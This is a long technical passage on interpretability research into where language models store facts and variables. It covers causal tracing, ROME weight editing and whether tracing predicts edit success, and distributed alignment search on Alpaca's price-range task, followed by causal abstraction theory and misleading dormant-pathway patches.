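Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Each fact is split into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). The experimenter corrupts the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors before the first layer, instead of swapping in another name. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, enough to hide what the subject is. The experimenter then restores one clean activation at a time, for every token and layer, and maps the recovered probability of the right object.

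The tracing effect of a state is the probability of the correct answer after restoring that state, minus its probability under noise alone. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the Space Needle as an example. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 once noise covers the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.6, its effect would be 0.599, about 65% of the probability lost to the noise.

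Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, could already complete. The noise cut the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a state recovered much of the loss in two places, the last token of the prompt in the late layers and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is expected, since the model's prediction comes from that token. At the last token of the subject, restoring only the state at layer 15 raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

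A state in the residual stream is a running total, so this result doesn't show which blocks contributed to it. The team therefore restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. Restoring one block at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention blocks recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

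A further test checked whether the MLP blocks process the subject's representation or merely pass it along. The researchers restored a clean state at the last subject token but froze the MLP blocks at that token at their noisy outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so a clean subject vector was useful only if later MLP blocks could process it. Restoring states in higher layers still had an effect, because the processing had already happened. Freezing attention blocks produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

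From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt. The proposal specifies a type of block, a range of layers and a token position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact equally well.

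Maps of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar, although some facts were exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. The model can usually identify the subject only at the last word of its name, but sometimes an earlier word is enough.

### How the measurement changes the map

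Meng and colleagues located facts in middle layers by corrupting the input with noise, restoring layers in groups and measuring probabilities. Zhang and Nanda varied all three choices on the same kind of facts, and the location was less definite when they used other methods.

Changing the type of corruption had the largest effect. As the first section described, swapping one landmark for another instead of adding noise almost eliminated the peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had tried several kinds of noise and found much the same map each time, but comparing them could not reveal a problem common to all noise.

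Zhang and Nanda looked for such a problem in the better-understood name task in GPT-2 Small. On 500 clean prompts, the name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. When the researchers changed which name repeats, the heads behaved as usual, with the two names exchanged. With noise instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it (0.49) after noise. Noise had apparently damaged the parts that use the restored signal, as well as hiding the name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a different task and a smaller model.

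Restoring layers in groups also made the map's peak sharper. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects of restoring each layer alone. The restored layers may cooperate, or may jointly keep corrupted information out, so a peak found this way describes the whole group rather than the layer at its centre.

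The last subject token seems important partly because of measuring probabilities. When the researchers swapped names, this token had 4.33 times as much total effect as the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the last token had less effect than the middle ones when measured by logit difference (a ratio of 0.77).

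Even with a fixed method, the wording of the prompt can move the peak. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL through three phrasings. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two phrasings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few examples from a software demonstration, and the peaks fell in roughly the same region of the network, but if a fact sits in one layer, rewording the prompt should not move the peak.

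General rules are spread across more layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the same rules written as formulas, verbal descriptions and worked instances. In Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, the traced effect peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions and in middle layers for instances, so editing one layer could change how a model states a rule without changing how it applies the rule.

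### The ROME edit

Patching an activation changes only a single run, but a stored fact should be in the weights, so Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing one weight matrix, *W*, in one MLP block. The block expands its input into a long vector of neuron activations, then multiplies that vector by *W* to produce its output. They treated *W* as a memory, with the neuron activations as the key and the output as the value. The key for "Space Needle" retrieves a vector that carries facts about the Space Needle.

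Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. Find the key *k*. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", record the neuron activations at the last subject token, and average them.
2. Find the value *v*. Search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP block produces it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
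3. Change *W* so that *k* now retrieves *v*, while disturbing other memories as little as possible.

Step 3 has an exact solution:

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*

Here *C* records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and *u* is the key *k* with the directions that many keys share scaled down. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*, the intended output. Any other key *q* produces its old output plus (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*q* / *u*ᵀ*k*. If this fraction is 0.02, the output for *q* moves only 2% as far as the output for the Space Needle. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, so it has rank one.

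To test ROME, the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. An edit should carry over to the paraphrases and leave the similar subjects alone. In 7,500 of these edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false object more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true object remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9% on paraphrases but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%, because it taught the model to give the new answer too widely.

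Meng and colleagues then edited at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This agreed with the average trace, and they took this as confirmation that they knew where the model stored facts.

ROME has weaknesses, some of which follow from its formula. The update divides by *u*ᵀ*k*, so it becomes very large when that value is near zero. Researchers had already found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues reproduced it by editing GPT-2 XL to put China on the continent of Antarctica. The size of the update was three orders of magnitude outside its normal range, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. A corrected version of ROME made the same edit without this damage. The edits also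 work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change the answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark.

### Tracing effects and edit success

Tracing and editing could both give their highest average results in the middle layers even if their results differed for nearly every fact. Traces for different facts might peak in different layers, and edits might succeed regardless of where the traces peaked. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

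They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT (which spreads an update over several layers) normally edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. The rewrite score of an edit is the increase in the false object's probability, divided by the largest increase possible:

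rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. For each layer, they also computed a tracing effect, which is the fraction of the probability removed by the noise that returned when they restored five MLP layers at a time. They took the largest effect across the token positions.

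Edits generally did not work better at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, so facts with a strong trace there were slightly harder to rewrite there, and it was close to zero at most other layers. If the best place to edit a fact were where it is stored, the correlation should have been positive.

The researchers then fitted regressions that predict the rewrite score and compared their *R*², the share of the variation in scores that each one accounts for. The choice of layer alone gave an *R*² of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and both together gave 0.948, so the tracing effect adds almost nothing to the prediction once the edited layer is known.

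The result held for paraphrases, similar subjects, GPT-2 XL, another set of facts, other window sizes, a localisation method that sets activations to zero, and harder edits. These checks help answer the objection that the original test was too easy. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 0.947 probably reflects that one layer's poor score.

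### Editing problems that resemble tracing

ROME inserts a falsehood into a model given a normal prompt, while tracing recovers a truth from a noisy prompt. Hase and colleagues suspected that this mismatch hid a real connection between tracing and editing results, so they designed editing problems closer to tracing. Their example prompt was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with the true answer "Spain".

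| Editing problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual one) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more probable |

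"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested several kinds of edit using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and adding the causal tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Even erasing a fact, where knowing its location would seem most useful, worked no better at the layers where tracing had found it.

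The connection was strongest in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where the trace explained about 3% more of the variation. Fact Amplification has the same target and aim and differs only in using a normal prompt, so the noise must account for the difference. Tracing was thus slightly informative about edits that have to work on a noisy subject, but nobody needs such edits in practice. Even for these edits, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

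### Why a sound trace can fail to say where to edit

Hase and colleagues conclude that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, not that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing measures which states carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt. Editing depends on where a change to the weights can alter the answer, and several places may work equally well. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what others contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that eventually adds 9 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer, although the old fact is still in layers 16 to 20.

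This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers, but Hase and colleagues point out a difficulty with this hypothesis. Arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, because later layers depend on certain information already being present, so it is odd that facts can enter at almost any depth.

Some evidence suggests that an edited fact takes a different route through the network than the original. Benz and colleagues converted the residual stream of GPT-2 XL into word scores after every layer to see when an answer emerges. For "Elon Musk was born in", a word related to South Africa first entered the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored fact with another,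 the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. However, this is a single fact, and an edit in the right location could also make the answer emerge early if it produced an unusually strong signal.

If an edit can succeed away from where a fact is stored, its success is weak evidence of location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this with attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. The experimenters optimised changes to 16 of these heads and found that this made the model truthful about as effectively as training the whole model to be truthful. But optimised changes to 16 randomly chosen heads were often just as effective, so the result was not good evidence that truthfulness was located in the original heads. Those heads had looked special under a standard, unoptimised intervention. An editing experiment therefore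 can't support a claim about location without a comparison with random components. Meng's comparison across layers and tokens was better designed than most in this respect.

The choice of layer still matters. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, and compared the best layer for each fact with one fixed layer per model. The fixed layer was usually almost as good. On one set of facts in GPT-2 XL, it scored 0.999 for rewriting, against 1.000 for the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps were on a set of biographies, where the fixed layer scored 0.826 and the best layers scored 0.890. Good layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets, so they seem to depend on the model rather than the fact. That would explain why tracing one fact is so uninformative about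 where to edit it.

Datta and colleagues then looked for a quick way to find the fixed layer. For each layer, they compared the weight changes that would strengthen the old fact with those that would strengthen the new one, and chose the layer where the two aligned most strongly across a sample of edits. In GPT-2 XL this beat causal tracing on overall score in nearly every comparison, but by only about 2% on average. On the biographies, the rewriting score was 0.748 with their method and 0.689 with tracing, both well below the 0.826 from exhaustive search. Tracing did beat picking a layer at random, so its results averaged over many facts are of some use in choosing a layer. Researchers still use them for this. *Moir* (2026), for instance, selects six neighbouring layers in each model by their total tracing effect, which in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at layer 4.

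### Editing the step that looks up the fact

All these tests count an edit as successful if the model's answers change. A model could give the new answer and still retain the old fact, which an attacker or a differently worded question might bring out. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation helps prevent this, provided it identifies the right step of the computation.

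One account divides the recall of a fact into lookup, in which MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream, and extraction, in which later components turn that information into an answer. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output. On this account, that favours extraction, which is easier to detect because it acts directly on the answer, while lookup is spread over several layers. An edit to extraction may change how the model answers one kind of question but leave the knowledge available for answering other kinds.

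To find the lookup step, the researchers trained probes to read the sports of 1,567 athletes from the activations after every layer. They chose the MLP layers at which the probes' accuracy rose sharply, because those layers were presumably adding the information. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so there they used path patching twice, first to find the components that act directly on the answer and then to find the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

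The team then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to name a different sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected components. Each localisation had the same number of trainable parameters. Afterwards, the team used three tests to check whether the old facts remained.

The first was a multiple-choice version of the questions. Only the edits to lookup layers carried over well, and models edited there chose the new sport with accuracy more than 40% higher than models edited at the other locations. In the second test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half, because if an edit only hides knowledge, relearning part of it may bring back the rest. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the facts the edits were meant to remove when causal tracing had guided the edits, and about 20% when the edits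 were to lookup layers. Finally, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-guided edits, and much less well after the lookup edits.

The advantage did not hold in every test. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most localisations did about equally well, and lookup was only slightly ahead on the multiple-choice questions. The relearning test was informative only for the small sets of athletes, because in the CounterFact experiments the facts did not return under any method. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis that may be hard to repeat for knowledge less tidy than an athlete's sport.

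Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, which in Guo and colleagues' experiments often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. The two groups disagree about whether this counts against localisation in general. The rewrite scores that Hase and colleagues used mostly measure whether the model's answers change, and editing any of many layers can change them. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old knowledge had been removed, and found that this depended on which layers were edited. The layers that worked best were MLP layers that enrich the representation of a subject, which is roughly the mechanism Meng and colleagues had proposed.

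### Other architectures

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-type models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 autoregressive models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. When they restored layers at the last subject token, early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while early attention layers had the largest effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

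They then took a run with a clean state restored, severed one module by putting its corrupted output back, and measured how much of the tracing effect disappeared. They did this in the layers where the restoring effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
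| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In the two Qwen-type models, severing the attention layers that mattered most when restored had little effect. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can reach the token through other attention paths. These layers would then resemble a component of the OR network from the first section, sufficient to bring the answer back but not necessary for it.

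To settle the conflict, the researchers used a cruder test. They set the outputs of attention or MLP blocks at the last subject token to zero, five neighbouring layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were still related to the subject. This number fell substantially after zeroing early attention in the Qwen-type models and after zeroing early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. They concluded that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers and that editing methods should change those layers instead.

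That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Attention is the only part of a transformer that can combine "Space" and "Need" with "le", so blocking it may prevent the MLP layers from receiving the full name, and restoring it would give them the name back. Both results would follow even if the MLPs held the fact, and the large losses from severing MLPs in Qwen suggest that they do. The split between model families is also uneven. Early attention mattered when restored in GPT-2 Large and when blocked in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

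Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the early-to-middle MLP layers as the main site in Qwen and early attention as a secondary one. They mainly studied a different kind of model, the masked diffusion model, which starts from a row of blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order, and can use the text on both sides of a blank. Every token of the subject's name can therefore attend to the whole name, which removes one reason to expect the last subject token to be special.

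Researchers compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of matching size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Dream's training started from the weights of Qwen2.5. To trace a fact, they added blanks after the prompt and read the probability of the right answer at the first blank. In all four models, the main site was the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The peak there was lower and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts on which the paired models were equally confident.

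Editing also worked best at the last subject token, but the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, as Hase and colleagues would have predicted. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing them. ROME does not depend on attention, since it can treat any matrix that multiplies a vector as a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several weight matrices in Mamba, a language model without attention heads.

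The diffusion models differed on longer answers. Editing a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami" requires it to produce two tokens. The table gives the share of edits that produced the new answer, by answer length.

| Model | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (ordinary) | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 92% | 60% | 33% | 27% |
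| Qwen (ordinary) | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Dream (diffusion) | 97% | 88% | 47% | 34% |

The failures came from how the edit was fitted, not from which layers it changed. The method searched for a value that produces the whole answer when every position is blank, but a diffusion model fills in some positions before others, and the value had never been fitted to a partly filled answer. Among four-token edits to LLaDA that succeeded with every position blank, revealing the first correct token made the model get at least one of the others wrong 53% of the time. When Park and Jo also fitted the value to partly filled answers, while editing the same layers, LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73%.

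## Variables of an algorithm found in directions of Alpaca's activations

With causal tracing and path patching, researchers start from the parts of a network and then work out what each part does. Researchers can instead start from an algorithm that would solve the task and look for where the network holds the algorithm's variables. If overwriting the activations at one of those places changes the output just as changing the variable would, that is evidence that the network uses the algorithm and holds the variable there.

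In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for the variables of an algorithm in the activations of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model built by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. They used a price-tagging game in which each prompt gave two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and an amount, and told Alpaca to answer yes if the amount lay between the bounds and no otherwise. The bounds and amounts were random numbers from 0.00 to 9.99. The gap between the bounds was always from 2.50 to 7.50, because Alpaca made too many mistakes with smaller or larger gaps. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts within this range correctly.

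The team wrote down four algorithms that Alpaca might be using.

| Algorithm | Variable computed on the way | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | Check the upper bound as well, and answer yes if both hold |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | Answer yes if both are true |
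| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two bounds | Answer yes if the amount is no further from the mid-point than half the gap between the bounds |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, held together as one interval | Answer yes if the amount lies in the interval |

All four algorithms solve the task perfectly, so researchers cannot tell from correct answers alone which one Alpaca uses. The algorithms' outputs differ only when someone changes a variable partway through the computation.

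### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention runs a system on one input, the base, but sets one of its variables to the value it would have on another input, the source. The experimenter does this to both the algorithm and the network and checks whether their outputs agree. Here is a made-up pair of prompts for the algorithm with two boundaries.

| Run | Bounds | Amount | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
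|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.30 to 8.55 | 9.50 | True | False | No |
| Source | 2.00 to 5.00 | 1.00 | False | True | No |
| Base, with "below the upper bound" from the source | 1.30 to 8.55 | 9.50 | True | True | Yes |

To test whether some part of Alpaca holds "below the upper bound", a researcher can run Alpaca on the source prompt, save that part's activation, and copy it into the run on the base prompt. If the part does hold that variable, the output should change from "No" to "Yes". If it instead holds the mid-point of the bounds, the output should stay "No", because 9.50 is 6.00 away from the source's mid-point of 3.50, which is more than 3.625, half the gap between the base's bounds.

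In the network, this operation is activation patching, except that the algorithm determines the expected output in advance. That output can be an answer that neither prompt produces by itself. Both prompts in the example lead to "No", so a patch that only copied the source's answer could not produce "Yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Because there are only two possible answers, even a meaningless patch scores well above zero. The team put this chance score at about 0.50 for the two boundary algorithms and 0.60 for the other two, where one answer is more common than the other. The maximum is roughly 0.85, Alpaca's own accuracy, because Alpaca makes mistakes that the algorithms don't.

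### Learning where the variables are

The remaining difficulty is knowing which part to patch. Early studies of this kind had to guess, and a wrong guess can miss real structure. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges this limitation. Single neurons are usually a bad guess, because a variable can be a combination of neurons that also take part in other variables.

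A network could store one variable as the sum of two neurons' activations and another as their difference. Suppose the neurons hold 4 and 2 in the base run, so the sum is 6 and the difference is 2. In the source run they hold 1 and 1, so the sum is 2 and the difference is 0. To give the base run the source's sum but keep its own difference, an experimenter has to set the neurons to 2 and 0. Copying either neuron's activation from the source run would change both variables. Apart from scale, the sum and difference are the two activations measured along axes rotated by 45 degrees.

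Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such axes by learning a rotation.

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, a token position and the number of directions that each variable may occupy.
2. Start from a random rotation of the activation at that place. Alpaca's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the rotation is a matrix with about 16.8 million entries.
3. For each pair of prompts, rotate the base and source activations, swap the coordinates assigned to the variable, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
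4. Compare the output with the algorithm's and adjust the rotation to bring the two closer. The network's own weights never change.
5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy with the finished rotation.

The number of directions in step 1 is a guess, and trying every possible number would take thousands of searches. Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS instead learns the number along with the rotation. In successful searches, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the activation's dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 directions, which is a lot for a variable that can only be true or false. DAS is now standard enough that the benchmark MIB compares it with other methods for localising variables.

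### What the search found in Alpaca

The team searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at each token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best accuracy for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Approximate floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
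| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Each figure is the best over many places in the network and three random starts, which inflates the results for all four algorithms, but the two boundary algorithms still score far higher than the others. The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since a network that holds both true-or-false variables would also match the algorithm that tracks only one of them. The two-variable algorithm may have scored slightly lower because searching for two variables at once is harder.

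The successful alignments were concentrated in a few places. Accuracy was high around layer 10 just after the amount, fell over the next few tokens, and was high again in later layers at the final token. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca computes the two comparisons near the amount and later copies the results to the position where it answers.

A rotation with millions of adjustable entries could fit its training prompts without generalizing, so the team tested the alignments on other prompts. They trained one on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 on the first set and 0.95 on the second, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The accuracy of the two-variable algorithm was 0.83 both when irrelevant text was added before the instruction and when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".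 With "True" and "False", though, the match weakened in the last layers at the final token, where the network is presumably turning the variables into particular words.

On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the best accuracy was still 0.71, and the map of good and bad locations was similar to the original. The team suggests that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

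They also ran two control experiments. At one place in layer 10, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the accuracy of the algorithm with two boundaries from 0.83 to 0.53. They then applied Boundless DAS to a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, which could not do the task. Accuracy reached 0.69 at most, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most frequent answer, and the search could make this untrained model output "dog" and "give" just as well. But these alignments scored 0 on the carry-over tests, and also on a second untrained model with different random weights. The carry-over tests are therefore better evidence for the claim about Alpaca than the main accuracy scores.

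### When a network implements an algorithm

The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction. It defines when a simple system, such as an algorithm, is an accurate simplification of a complicated one, such as a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition in a form that fits DAS. It has three ingredients:

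- an invertible map that redescribes the network's activations in new coordinates without losing information (in the Alpaca study, the rotation);
- a separate group of these coordinates for each variable of the algorithm, with any others left unused;
- a rule for each group that translates the values of its coordinates into a value of the variable.

Write τ for the whole translation from network states to algorithm states, and ω for the matching translation from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that sets one or more of the groups,

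τ(network run under *i*) = algorithm run under ω(*i*)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same state as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. Matching outputs on ordinary inputs covers only the case with no intervention.

Psychologists test infants and chimpanzees on whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two identical shapes match two identical faces, and two different shapes match two different faces. The obvious algorithm has one variable for "the first pair is the same" and one for "the second pair is the same", and answers yes if the variables agree. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for this task, two neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ represent the objects in the first pair. Both neurons are 0 when the objects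 are the same, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The first variable is therefore true exactly when the two neurons are equal, and copying both neurons' values from another input has the same effect as copying the variable. In networks trained on the task, earlier work found no such group of neurons, but did find one after rotating the activations.

Experiments test only part of this definition, because they use only a sample of the values that the variables take on real inputs. Accuracy of 1 on every such intervention would show that the algorithm is a faithful description of the network over that set of inputs. It might not be the only one, since exhaustive searches of tiny networks find many algorithms that fit equally well. Accuracy of 0.86 shows only that the description is approximately right.

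A researcher still learns more from an interchange intervention than from a probe. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, set out three conditions that philosophers usually require before saying that an activation represents something. The activation must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and be capable of being wrong. A probe tests only whether the information is there. In the price example, the amount is 9.50 and the upper bound is 8.55, but the patched run contains the state for "below the upper bound", and the answer follows that false state.

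Causal scrubbing is a similar test. *Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats an explanation of a network as a list of activations that could be replaced without changing the behaviour. The experimenter replaces these with activations from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, if part of Alpaca matters only because it holds "above the lower bound", replacing its activation with one from any other prompt where that statement has the same truth value should leave the behaviour unchanged. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, the experimenter usually checks for a particular change in the output. Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues,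 2025) shows how to express causal scrubbing in the terms of its theory, along with activation patching, path patching, causal mediation analysis and DAS.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

DAS keeps whichever directions give the desired output when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed by using a pathway the network does not normally use, so the variable appears to be somewhere it is not.

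Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃, which equals *x*. Unit *h*₃ carries the input to the output. Unit *h*₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit *h*₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

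To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, an experimenter replaces only the part of the activation that lies along *v*:

patched activation = base activation + (*s* − *b*) × *v*

*s* and *b* measure how far the source and base activations extend along *v*. If the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which points halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, then *b* = 1/√2, *s* = 5/√2, and (*s* − *b*) × *v* = (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

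| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| *h*₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching *h*₃, although *h*₃ still holds 1 and patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone has no effect. The two inputs give *h*₁ different values. Because the direction combines *h*₁ and *h*₂, patching along it turns that difference into a change in *h*₂, which affects the output.

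Language models have many directions that make this possible. An MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations cannot affect anything downstream. If any of them varies with a property of the input, a search can pair it with a dormant direction.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this on the name task. The MLP block in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this block. DAS nevertheless found a direction in it that seemed to carry the position signal, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average.

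| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Share of answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP block had a large effect, but patching the entire block had almost none. This would be expected from a dormant pathway, since patching the whole block also gives the dormant directions their usual values. The researchers recommend the check in the third row for any direction in an MLP block. They split the direction into the part that the block's output weights ignore and the part that they pass on, then patch along the second part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch depended on variation that the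 network ignores.

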